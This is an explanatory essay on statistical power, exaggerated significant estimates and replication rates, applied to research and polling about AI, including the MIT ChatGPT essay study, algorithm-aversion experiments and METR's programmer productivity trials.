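An experiment with 100 people per group has a minimum detectable effect of d = 0.40. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, that is 20 percentage points, and it would be surprising if a paragraph about AI moved opinion that far. Suppose the true effect is 5 points, or d = 0.1. The standard error is 0.14, so the true effect is only 0.71 standard errors from zero. To be significant in the right direction, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, so chance has to add another 1.25, which happens about 10.5% of the time. Chance also makes the estimate significant in the wrong direction about 0.4% of the time, so the total power is about 11%.

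The researchers will probably find no significant effect, but a significant result would leave them worse off. The smallest significant estimate is 1.96 × 0.14, or 0.28, which is 2.8 times the true effect of 0.1. The average significant estimate is 0.34, so the exaggeration ratio is 3.4. About 3.5% of significant estimates have the wrong sign, and would suggest that the paragraph reduced support for the law when it actually increased it. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call an exaggerated estimate a type M error, for magnitude, and an estimate with the wrong sign a type S error. When the true effect is 0.1, this experiment cannot produce an estimate that is both significant and accurate, however carefully the researchers run it.

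The same calculation for other sample sizes, with the true effect still at 0.1, gives these results:

| People per group | Minimum detectable effect (d) | Power | Average exaggeration of significant results | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.93 | 6% | 7.9 times | 20% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 11% | 3.4 times | 3.5% |
| 500 | 0.18 | 35% | 1.7 times | under 0.1% |
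| 1,570 | 0.10 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |

A campaign group might test ten messages about AI, each on a different 200 people. If every message truly moves opinion by 5 points, the chance that at least one gives a statistically significant result is about two in three. That message will seem to have moved opinion by around 17 points, more than three times the true effect, and the group will put it in the press release. The exaggerated figure will reach legislators even if nobody has cheated and the other nine results are in an appendix.

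Researchers can also gain power without recruiting more people, by asking participants' opinions both before and after they read the text. This lets them subtract much of the variation between people that is unrelated to the text. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the experiment needs about half as many people for the same power. However, comparing a text's effect on two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, takes many more people than measuring its effect on everyone.

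### How many significant findings are true

The 5% threshold is easy to misread as a promise that 95% of significant findings are true. The real share also depends on power and on how plausible the tested ideas were to begin with. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are true. With 80% power they detect 160 of the true ones. Of the 800 false ideas, 5% give significant results by chance, which is 40. So 160 of the 200 significant findings, or 80%, are true. With 11% power the researchers detect only 22 true ideas, while the 40 false alarms remain, and the share that is true falls to 35%. In general, if π is the share of tested ideas that are true:

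share of significant findings that are true = (power × π) / (power × π + 0.05 × (1 − π))

| Share of tested ideas that are true | 80% power | 35% power | 11% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 88% | 69% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 35% |
| 5% | 46% | 27% | 10% |

The plausibility of a hypothesis matters at least as much as the power of the study testing it. A positive result from a well-powered test of an unlikely idea deserves less confidence than one from a low-powered test of an idea that had an even chance of being true. The physician John Ioannidis used this reasoning in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false.

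The formula assumes that every effect is either exactly zero or real, and that every test of a real effect has the same power. Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) reject both assumptions in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*. They argue that the effects people bother to study are rarely exactly zero, that no finite amount of data can separate a zero effect from a tiny one, and that researchers cannot design their studies to have 80% power without knowing the true effect in advance. They prefer to ask how often a significant result gets the direction of the effect right. To estimate this, they analysed about 180,000 studies from medicine, economics, psychology, political science and other fields, adjusting for the tendency of journals to publish significant results. Significance usually implied a high probability that the direction was right, but not a high probability that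 an exact repeat of the study would also be significant.

This is reassuring if the only question is whether a warning label makes people more or less cautious, but deciding whether the label is worth its cost also requires knowing the size of the effect, which low power distorts most.

### How much power published studies have

Calculating the power of a published test requires the true effect, which is unknown. In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022) used meta-analyses, which pool the estimates from many studies of one question. They took the pooled average as the true effect and calculated the chance of detecting it for each of 16,649 tests from 46 meta-analytic articles. A test had at least 80% power if its standard error was smaller than the pooled effect divided by 2.8.

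The median test had about 10% power, close to that of the experiment with 100 people per group. A fifth of the tests reached 50% power and a tenth reached 80%. Among the 7,775 significant results, 15% had the opposite sign to the pooled average, and those with the same sign were typically three times as large as the average. Theory predicts this much exaggeration at 10% power. Arel-Bundock and his co-authors found it without a power calculation, by dividing the published results by the published averages.

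They also asked 131 specialists in political science methods to guess what share of tests had at least 80% power. The average guess was 43%, about four times the measured share. Legislators and journalists are unlikely to be more sceptical than these specialists.

These power estimates may be too high, because they treat pooled effects as the true effects, and the published results being pooled are inflated. When Arel-Bundock and colleagues plotted all the test results, they found spikes at or just above the usual thresholds of significance, which are hard to explain unless non-significant results had been filtered out. They also tested the opposite possibility, that the pooled effects were too small, by multiplying every one by five, and a third of the tests still had less than 50% power.

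Wang, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Science*, give a much more favourable picture of the same discipline. They analysed about 748,000 estimates from environmental science, economics, medicine, political science and psychology, and compared each with the psychologist Jacob Cohen's fixed benchmarks of d = 0.2 for a small effect and 0.5 for a medium one. Median power to detect a medium effect was above 80% in psychology, economics and political science, but well below that in environmental science and medicine. Research in all five fields was substantially underpowered to detect small effects.

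They also repeated the calculation with pooled averages as the true effects. The two methods agreed in environmental science and medicine, partly agreed in psychology, and diverged sharply in economics and political science. Economics had seemed as underpowered as political science by the older method. *The power of bias in economics research* (Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2015) drew on more than 6,700 studies and estimated median power at 18% or less.

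Wang and colleagues attribute the low power estimates to the use of a pooled average as the benchmark. Suppose a message about AI and jobs raises support for regulation by 10 points in one country and lowers it by 8 in another. The average is close to zero, so every study appears to have far too little power to detect it, including those that correctly found a large effect in their own country. Some of the 15% of results with the "wrong" sign may likewise be correct for the place where researchers collected the data. Van Zwet and his co-authors compare each estimate with the effect in that study rather than with an average, which would help explain why they are more optimistic about whether estimates have the right sign, even though their collection includes the political science data.

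The fixed benchmarks also have a weakness, because real effects may be smaller than 0.5. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a medium effect is 25 points. An experiment needs only about 63 people per group to detect that, but a short text about AI is unlikely to have such a large effect. A small effect is 10 points, which is still a lot for a paragraph, and detecting it takes about 390 people per group. The small benchmark is more realistic for survey experiments on AI policy. By that measure, Wang and colleagues and Arel-Bundock's team agree that most published studies are too small, but they disagree about how far short the studies fall.

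### An experiment with 54 essay writers

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study of essay writing, is a good case for these calculations because it is widely cited and its groups were very small. The team divided 54 participants into three groups of 18, and each group kept to one tool, or none, for three sessions. In each session, participants wrote a 20-minute essay on a prompt from the SAT, the American college admission test. In a fourth session, 18 of them rewrote an essay on a topic from an earlier session, with former ChatGPT users now writing unaided and people who had written unaided now using ChatGPT. The team recorded brain activity, compared the essays' wording, had teachers and an AI judge score the essays, and interviewed the writers.

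The main measure was connectivity, the degree to which signals at different points on the scalp influence one another. It was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In the fourth session, participants who could no longer use ChatGPT showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, while those newly given it remembered more and showed more activity in several areas. The paper calls the lasting harm from relying on the tool "cognitive debt" and concludes that over four months ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed" on brain, language and behavioural measures.

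Kosmyna published before peer review, for the first time, partly because she feared a "GPT kindergarten". Chow reports that Kosmyna thought waiting eight months or more would be too slow for a problem already affecting children. She also called for "active legislation" and for testing such tools before schools adopt them. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) give a milder reason, which is that they wanted quick feedback on a pressing topic. They also ask journalists not to write that ChatGPT makes people "dumb", or to use words such as "harm", "damage" and "brain rot". The request is reasonable, but it's hard to reconcile with Kosmyna telling a magazine, based on a study of adults, that chatbots in kindergarten would be "absolutely bad and detrimental".

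With 18 people per group, the minimum detectable effect between two groups is 2.8 × √(2/18), or 0.93 standard deviations. With an effect that large, the average person in one group scores higher than 82% of the other group. Estimates below about 0.65 would not reach significance. If the true difference were 0.5, the power would be 32%, and significant estimates would be about 1.7 times too large on average. If the 18 people in the fourth session were split evenly, there were nine on each side, and the minimum detectable effect rises to 1.32, which would put the average person above 91% of the other group. These figures are slightly optimistic because the normal distribution understates the uncertainty in such small samples. However, averaging three essays from each person reduces the noise in the first three sessions. If a person's scores in different sessions have a correlation of 0.5, the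 minimum detectable effect there falls to about 0.76.

In *Commentary on Kosmyna*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation and estimated that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium effect with 95% power. With the usual 80% power and their other assumptions unchanged, it would need about 100, still nearly twice the number that took part. They also point out that some figures on particular essay topics are based on two to four essays per group.

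Their other criticisms are more serious than the one about sample size. The team ran up to 1,000 separate analyses on pairs of electrodes and did not make clear how consistently it had corrected for running so many. Even if no pair truly differed, 1,000 tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 significant connections, so the number of significant connections is hard to interpret without knowing how the team made the correction. Stanković and colleagues also found that the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools in the beta band, one of the frequency ranges, which goes against the study's headline claim. The paper's results and discussion sections disagree about which of these two groups quoted more accurately in the fourth session. One figure mentions a group that does not seem to exist in the design, and the team reports that 55 people finished but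 analyses 54 without explaining the difference.

Kosmyna had acknowledged some of the limits before the commentary appeared. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports her saying that the work can't show whether habitual use changes thinking in the long term, and that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can also mean inefficiency or overload. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told the magazine that the fourth session's results might have another explanation, because people rewriting an essay may draw on different mental resources from those writing a new one.

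The study's claims therefore deserve different amounts of trust. It is easy to believe that people who use ChatGPT remember less of their essays, because by the third session many of them were giving it the prompt and letting it do nearly all the work, and people struggle to quote text they didn't write. The difference could well be large enough to detect with 18 people per group. The more important claim for schools, that the effect persists after people stop using the tool, rests on the fourth session. That session had the fewest participants and a different task, and the paper's account of it is inconsistent.

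The critics overreach in one place too. They conclude that there was no effect on quoting because the search group and the unaided group did not differ significantly, but groups of 18 are too small to show that.

### Whether low power discredits a significant result

Once a study has produced a significant result, Lengersdorff and Lamm (2025) see little justification for dismissing it because of low power alone, though many reviewers would reject it for its sample size. In *With Low Power Comes Low Credibility?*, they agree that researchers should not run underpowered studies, which mostly waste time and money.

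Lengersdorff and Lamm argue that it is inconsistent for a frequentist to call a significant result from a small study "probably false". Significance tests belong to frequentist statistics, which doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses. But the criticism requires an assumption about how likely the hypothesis was beforehand, which is π in the formula for the share of true findings. They are right, but this won't matter to policymakers, who have to judge how likely claims are and aren't committed to one school of statistics.

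The Bayesian argument is more interesting, and a calculation can test it. A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here, one hypothesis is that a text has no effect, and the other is that its effect is exactly 0.1. If an effect of 0.1 is δ standard errors from zero and the estimate is z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is e^(zδ − δ²/2). Suppose three studies of different sizes all report z = 2, which gives a p-value of 0.046.

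| People per group | Power if d = 0.1 | Estimated d | Bayes factor for d = 0.1 against no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 0.28 | 3.2 |
| 1,570 | 80% | 0.07 | 5.4 |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The small study modestly supports an effect, and the medium-sized one supports it only slightly more. In the largest study, the same p-value is evidence against an effect of 0.1, because a study that precise should have produced a much larger z if the effect were that large. So Lengersdorff and Lamm are right that evidence cannot be ranked by power alone. The formula for the share of true findings obscures this because it counts every significant result equally, whether the result barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it.

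Their conclusion is only about whether an effect exists, but most policy arguments also depend on its size. In the table's first row, the data favour an effect of 0.1 over none by about three to one, yet the study reports 0.28, which is the number campaigners will cite. Low power is a good reason to disbelieve that number, even when it's a bad reason to disbelieve the effect's direction.

The calculation also assumes that the reader would have seen the study whatever it found. If researchers run 20 independent analyses and report one that came out significant, that result favours an effect of 0.1 over no effect by only 1.4 to one when each analysis has 11% power, and by only 1.6 to one with 80% power. Selective reporting therefore leaves significant results from large studies almost as uninformative as those from small ones. Lengersdorff and Lamm warn in the Association for Psychological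 Science's *Powerful Myths* that high power does not protect a study from selective reporting. In *With Low Power Comes Low Credibility?* they suggest that concerns about low power may often reflect a suspicion of questionable research practices, such as trying many analyses and publishing the best. They want critics to raise that suspicion openly instead of using low power as a stand-in for it.

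An outsider can read a sample size off the first page of a paper, but finding out how many analyses the researchers tried requires a preregistration or their full data. A small sample is a reasonable warning sign when nothing else is available, but it should prompt the reader to look for the other problems, as it did with the commentary on the ChatGPT study. If the MIT team had preregistered one comparison, made it on 18 people per group and found a very large difference, the right response would have been to believe the direction of the effect, doubt its size and ask for a bigger study.

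Lengersdorff and Lamm also object to calling a study "underpowered" without saying what effect size it is underpowered to detect. A test's power depends on the size of the effect. With 18 people per group, power is about 9% for a d of 0.2, 32% for 0.5 and 85% for 1.0. So whether the ChatGPT study was too small depends on how much the brains of people writing and people pasting are likely to differ. A critic who assumes a medium effect should justify it, as should an author who assumes a huge one.

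### Power calculated from a study's own result

Authors sometimes try to settle this by calculating power from the effect they have just found. This adds no information, because the resulting "observed power" is just the p-value converted to another scale. A result that only just reaches p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, whatever the topic or sample size, and smaller p-values give higher observed power. In the experiment with 100 people per group and a true effect of 0.1, the average significant estimate would give an observed power of 68%, when the true power is 11%. The estimate is inflated because it had to be large to reach significance, so the power calculated from it is inflated too.

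The opposite misuse is to calculate observed power after a non-significant result, find it low, and conclude that the study missed a real effect because its sample was too small. But a non-significant result always gives low observed power, so the calculation can't distinguish a missed effect from an absent one. John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey made this criticism in 2001, and most statisticians accept it.

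Schimmack (2026), in *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations*, also accepts it but thinks the usual lesson is too broad. He discusses a study with groups of 52 and 74 people and an estimated d of 0.43. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 0.80, so the study's true power could have been anywhere from 6% to 99%. He agrees that this range is too wide to be useful, but points out that a researcher who plans the next study around the same estimate, as textbooks recommend, faces the same uncertainty. He is right about the inconsistency. The better remedy is to plan around the smallest effect that would matter for the decision, which does not depend on anybody's earlier estimate.

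He identifies two situations in which power calculated from results is informative. The first is a very strong result. An estimate six standard errors from zero has a confidence interval that starts at about four, and even a true effect of four standard errors would give about 98% power. The second is a set of studies. If five studies each had a 30% chance of a significant result, the chance that all five would succeed is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400, so such a run of successes would suggest that some failures went unpublished.

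The political science figures allow a rough version of this check. Half the tests had at most 10% power, another 30% had at most 50%, the next tenth at most 80%, and the top tenth at most 100%. Even if every test had the highest power in its band, only 38% should have been significant, but 47% were. Some of the excess could come from effects that differ between studies, as Wang and colleagues argue, but together with the spikes just above the thresholds it suggests that authors and journals left some non-significant results unreported. A legislator has the same reason to be suspicious when an advocate lists eight small experiments that are all significant and all favour the same AI policy.

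## What large replication projects found

If journals mostly publish significant results from studies with low power, many of those results should shrink or vanish when researchers test them again on new people. Over the past decade or so, researchers have run hundreds of these tests, called replications, to see how often published findings survive. The largest project, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), reported its main results in April 2026. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for it because it wanted automated ways to judge how far to trust a research claim.

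### Half of the findings in 164 papers

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, started from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, sampled at random from 62 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They made 1,500 of these eligible. After that the sample became less random, because each replication needed a team with the right skills and enough money. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the finished ones. Nobody knows whether studies that are cheap to repeat are more or less reliable than expensive ones.

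Every claim was a positive result, usually with a p-value below 0.05. The teams reused the original materials where they could get them. Some collected new data, and others used existing data that the original study had not. Reviewers criticised each plan in advance, and the teams preregistered it. Power to detect an effect of the original size averaged 97% in the replications with new data and 87% in the others, so if the published effects had been accurate, more than nine in ten replications should have succeeded.

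Replications gave a significant result in the original pattern for 49.3% of papers, with a confidence interval from 43.8% to 54.7%. For 40.4% they gave no significant result, and for 9.7% they gave a significant result in the opposing pattern. Chance alone would not explain that 9.7%, since a replication of an effect that is exactly zero comes out significant in the wrong direction only 2.5% of the time. Some effects probably reverse between settings.

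The replications also found smaller effects. Tyner and his co-authors measured effects with the correlation coefficient r, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. In an experiment with two equal groups and a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, r equals the gap between the groups, so these medians correspond to gaps of 25 and 10 percentage points.

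Some of the failed replications may have tested real effects that are much smaller than the published estimates. The median replication had 545 participants, and a study of that size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.10 about 35% of the time.

Education had the highest success rate of the six fields (63%) and economics had the lowest (42.5%). But education contributed only 13 papers, and chance could easily have produced all the differences between fields.

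### Why 13 measures of success disagree

The 49.3% success rate depends on calling a replication successful when it is statistically significant and shows the original pattern. Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other measures, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. To see how the measures can disagree, suppose the original study found r = 0.25 in 206 people and the replication found r = 0.10 in 545, which are the median figures for the project. The last column of the table shows the result for this pair under seven of the measures.

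| Measure | A replication succeeds if | Papers that succeeded | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication's confidence interval | it contains the original estimate | 28.6% | Failure |
| Bayes factor | the new data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 35.5% | Failure |
| Original's confidence interval | it contains the new estimate | 38.6% | Failure |
| Statistical significance | the new result is significant in the original pattern | 49.3% | Success |
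| Prediction interval | the gap between the estimates is no larger than chance error in both studies allows | 51.2% | Success |
| Small telescopes | the new estimate is not clearly below an effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69.3% | Success |
| Meta-analysis | the two studies pooled give a significant result in the original pattern | 74.8% | Success |

The replication in the example has a confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.18. The interval excludes zero, so the result is significant, but it also excludes the original estimate of 0.25, which therefore looks wrong. A supporter could truthfully tell a committee that the finding replicated, even though a critic could also truthfully say that the replication ruled out the original estimate.

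The two measures based on confidence intervals are strict partly because they count an effect larger than the original as a failure. The first also gets harder to pass as the replication's sample grows, because the interval narrows. Meta-analysis is generous because it counts the original result again, and that result was in the project only because it was positive. Tyner and his co-authors say it may be useful only where it is safe to assume that nobody selected results for publication, which it rarely is. The measures also cover different numbers of papers, from 108 to all 164, because some need statistics that not every study provides.

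### Repeating the analysis and predicting the outcome

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that a SCORE team also tested reproducibility by trying to repeat published analyses on the same data. The data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Among the 143 papers the team could test, 74% gave approximately the published result and 54% gave it precisely. These figures were 91% and 77% where the original authors had shared both data and code, but 38% and 11% where the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of the failures with rebuilt datasets may have come from errors in the rebuilding.

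A second team tested robustness, meaning whether a finding survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts each chose their own way to answer the original question. Only 34% of their results came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect. In 74% of the analyses, the broader conclusion agreed with the original paper, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. A confidence interval describes the chance error in one analysis, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing among reasonable analyses.

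People were fairly good at predicting which findings would replicate. Forecasters who discussed claims in small teams were right 76% of the time, and those who traded on the outcomes in a market were right 78% of the time, on the best-performing metric for each method. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right only about half the time. Earlier work had similar results, including *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which pooled four studies of expert forecasts. Three automated systems did worse, and none was consistently effective. SCORE began in 2019, so their results are a poor guide to what current language models could do.

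Papers that did well on one of these tests were not much more likely to do well on another. A paper with shared data and flawless code can still report a finding that holds only for the people in its sample.

### Earlier projects and the online experiments

SCORE's result was unsurprising given earlier projects. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a network of psychologists, published repeats of 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the originals had found statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. In 2016 a team led by the economist Colin Camerer replicated 11 of 18 laboratory experiments in economics, and in 2018 it replicated 13 of 21 social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues tested each of 28 psychology findings in dozens of laboratories, and about half replicated. The projects were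 small, so the differences between their rates may be due to chance. For example, 11 successes out of 18 are compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 83%.

Most of these projects repeated laboratory studies. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, is more relevant to research on messages about AI usage, which usually recruits participants online. The team started with 41 experiments that the journal *PNAS* had published between 2015 and 2018, all run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After 162 social scientists bet on which would replicate, the team repeated the 12 rated most likely to succeed, the 12 rated least likely, and two chosen at random. The replications averaged 1,018 participants, against 292 in the originals.

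Fourteen of the 26 replications succeeded, or 54%, including 10 of the 12 that market traders considered most likely to succeed and 4 of the 12 they considered least likely. The average effect was 0.56 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.25 in the replications, or 45% of the original size. Effects that replicated were about 70% as large as published, while those that failed to replicate were about 3% as large.

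### How many people a shrunken effect needs

The number of people needed to detect a correlation r with 80% power is approximately:

n ≈ (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For small correlations, z is almost equal to r. The formula gives about 123 people for r = 0.25 and about 780 for r = 0.10. A researcher who believes the typical published effect (r = 0.25) and recruits 123 people therefore has about a 20% chance of detecting the typical replication effect (r = 0.10).

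As a rule of thumb, a reader can multiply a newly published effect by 0.4 and expect a proper test of it to need about six times as many people as the published effect implies. If an experiment reports that a paragraph about AI raised support for a law by 15 points, the best single guess for a repeat is about 6 points. The online experiments suggest that a repeat would seldom find an effect that size. It would more often find one near 10 points or near zero, and 6 is roughly the average of the two.

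The discount should be larger for striking results. In SCORE, the median correlation fell from 0.28 in the published studies to 0.11 in replications with new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 in replications with existing data.

The rule doesn't apply to poll percentages, because pollsters publish results whether or not they are statistically significant. SCORE tested positive claims backed by a statistical inference, such as a difference between groups or an effect of a treatment. Its results don't imply that the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast is half what Pew and AP-NORC found.

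### What held up about aversion to algorithms

None of the large projects set out to test research on attitudes to AI. A famous finding in that field comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported that people lose confidence in a forecasting algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People then often choose the human, even when they have seen the algorithm do better. In 2018 the same researchers reported that letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts slightly reduced this aversion. This matters to policy because it suggests that keeping a human in control makes people more willing to use an automated system.

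Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, ran a preregistered study with a different task to test again whether people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out at given times. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. The 23-point difference has a confidence interval of about 9 to 36 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not.

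Bohlen and his colleagues also showed half the participants charts of how the model reached its forecasts. This transparency, which many AI laws require in some form, raised use of the model by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The team calculated that detecting its small apparent effect on people's accuracy with 95% power would take 1,289 participants. The data are compatible with anything from a 10-point drop to an 18-point rise in use of the model, so the study provides little evidence on whether explanations help.

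The evidence for aversion to AI is broader but weaker than its fame suggests. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 10 percentage points on an evenly split question. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effects and also found a small reluctance. The two results are not independent, because both teams drew on published research about the same question. Any exaggeration in the published studies also carries over into the averages.

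The average also depends on how researchers set up the comparison. Zehnle and her co-authors found the strongest resistance to robots and other AI with a body, and smaller effects in more realistic studies. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, point out that most experiments show people only the latest performance of a human or an AI. In their own experiments with 905 participants, the preference for humans shrank significantly when people saw both improve over time. Readers therefore can't check a claim that "people don't trust AI" without knowing which kind of AI and which task it refers to.

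### Whether the old rates apply to new studies

The papers in SCORE date from 2009 to 2018, while most of the studies that advocates now cite on AI date from 2023 or later. The Center for Open Science notes that journals have since strengthened their rules on sharing data and code, and suggests that newer work might hold up better.

There is little evidence that preregistration and large samples make findings more likely to replicate. In 2023 four laboratories reported that effects they had found using both practices were almost as large when replicated. The journal retracted their paper the following year, partly because they had not preregistered the analyses behind its main claim, although the paper said they had. The practices may still work, but the retracted paper can't be used as evidence that they do.

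Preregistration and large samples also solve different problems. A preregistered plan stops researchers from trying 20 analyses and reporting the best, which matters a great deal when analysts with the same data disagree as often as they did in SCORE. It doesn't prevent the exaggerated effects that come with 50 people per group, or require a campaign group to publish results for messages that didn't work.

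There is also reason to expect some AI research to replicate less often than SCORE's sample. Tyner's team drew on peer-reviewed papers from well-known journals, while much of the research in AI policy debates consists of preprints, company reports and surveys by advocacy groups. A sensible starting estimate is even odds of replication for a single significant finding from a modest sample, and much better odds for a large preregistered study with a result far beyond the significance threshold.

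### How a finding about AI expires

A replication can fail because the original result was wrong, or because the world has changed since. Tyner and his co-authors give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, depending on which feature of the original mattered. This problem is severe in research on AI, because "a chatbot" in 2023 and "a chatbot" in 2026 are different products, and a company may have withdrawn the older one.

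In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised experiment in which experienced open-source programmers worked on some tasks with AI tools and on others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Sceptics of the industry's productivity claims cited the result widely.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

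METR ran into trouble because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more programmers to refuse. AI would probably have helped most with the missing people and tasks, so METR thinks the true gain was larger than its estimates. The 2025 result may well have been right about the tools of early 2025, but anyone citing it in late 2026 as a fact about AI and programming is describing tools that programmers have stopped using. The original design can no longer reliably measure the tools that replaced them.

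Findings about attitudes to AI also seem to go out of date, though more slowly. Zehnle and her co-authors found that aversion to AI had weakened over two decades of experiments and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly in judgements of how competent AI is. According to *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade business school, the decline has been strongest since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Growing familiarity is the obvious explanation, but the same pattern would appear if early studies were small and exaggerated the aversion, and later ones were larger and more accurate. Separating the two explanations would take repeating the same experiment every year, with the same materials and a large sample.

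Replication as researchers now practise it is too slow for findings about particular AI systems, which would be out of date by the time the results appeared. In January 2022, Holzmeister's team began repeating experiments from 2015 to 2018, and SCORE published its results at least seven years after the newest of its papers. Zehnle and her co-authors have tried a quicker approach in *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, where other researchers can submit new effects to add to the pooled data. The pooled average stays up to date as long as people keep running new studies, but it still gives weight to experiments on systems that nobody uses any more.

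## Claims that one group differs from another

Claims about differences between groups have a worse replication record than other findings. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) discusses an analysis by Altmejd and colleagues of 131 replication attempts from four earlier projects. In 41 of the original studies, the main result was an interaction, meaning that the size of an effect differed between groups or conditions. Eight of those (20%) replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90 (53%), a gap that chance alone would almost never produce. Altmejd's team suspected that the causes were low statistical power, measurement error in more than one variable, and researchers looking for a subgroup effect after the main result had failed.

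People who argue about AI policy often claim that one group differs from another, for example that Republicans distrust regulation, that women worry more than men, or that experts know better than the public. Such a claim usually comes from the same survey as the headline figure, so readers tend to trust it as much as that figure.

### Why a group's figure is weaker than the headline

Suppose a poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, includes 150 people under 30. For those 150, an evenly split answer has a standard error of √(0.25/150), or 4.1 points, and a margin of error of 8.0 points. If 55% of them want stricter rules on AI, the true figure could be from 47% to 63%. Weighting widens the margin further, to 10.3 points with the design effect of 1.67 that the Annenberg survey reported. A comparison between two groups includes the sampling error of both.

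| People in the group | Margin before weighting | Margin after weighting | Margin on the gap between two such groups, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 300 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 150 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 |
| 75 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 20.7 |

Comparisons between groups often rest on small samples. In a July 2025 poll of 1,000 Americans by UMass Amherst (2025), 20% of the sample was under 30, 13% was African American and 5% was Asian. If the interviews were split the same way, the figures for Asian Americans, which appear in the same table as those for men and women, came from about 50 people and had a margin of error of 14 points before weighting. In a Harvard survey of 89 people, even an equal split between experts and others would leave a margin of error of about 21 points on the difference between them.

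Pollsters rarely publish margins of error for subgroups. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) reported a margin of 2.6 points for its April 2025 sample of 1,407 registered voters and offered subgroup margins "upon request". Republicans made up 29% of that sample, or about 408 people, and the formula for a simple random sample gives them a margin of 4.9 points.

A claim about subgroups can be sound even when no margin of error is given for them. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that voters "across party lines" wanted guardrails on AI, but gives margins only for its two whole samples. In toss-up House districts, 81% of 2,830 voters preferred guardrails and 8% preferred no regulation. If one party made up a third of that sample, its support could be below half only if about 97% of everyone else were in favour, so the claim about parties is probably safe. A claim about one district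 would be much weaker. The poll covered ten districts, and with about 283 voters in each, the margin would be 7.6 points instead of the 2.4 reported for the whole sample.

### Whether a message works better on one group

Experiments have a harder version of this problem. Suppose researchers show a text about AI to half of N people and nothing to the other half, and each half contains equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual answers. The main effect is the average with the text minus the average without it. Each average comes from N/2 people, so:

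standard error of the main effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the text's effect on Democrats minus its effect on Republicans. That calculation uses four averages, each from N/4 people:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

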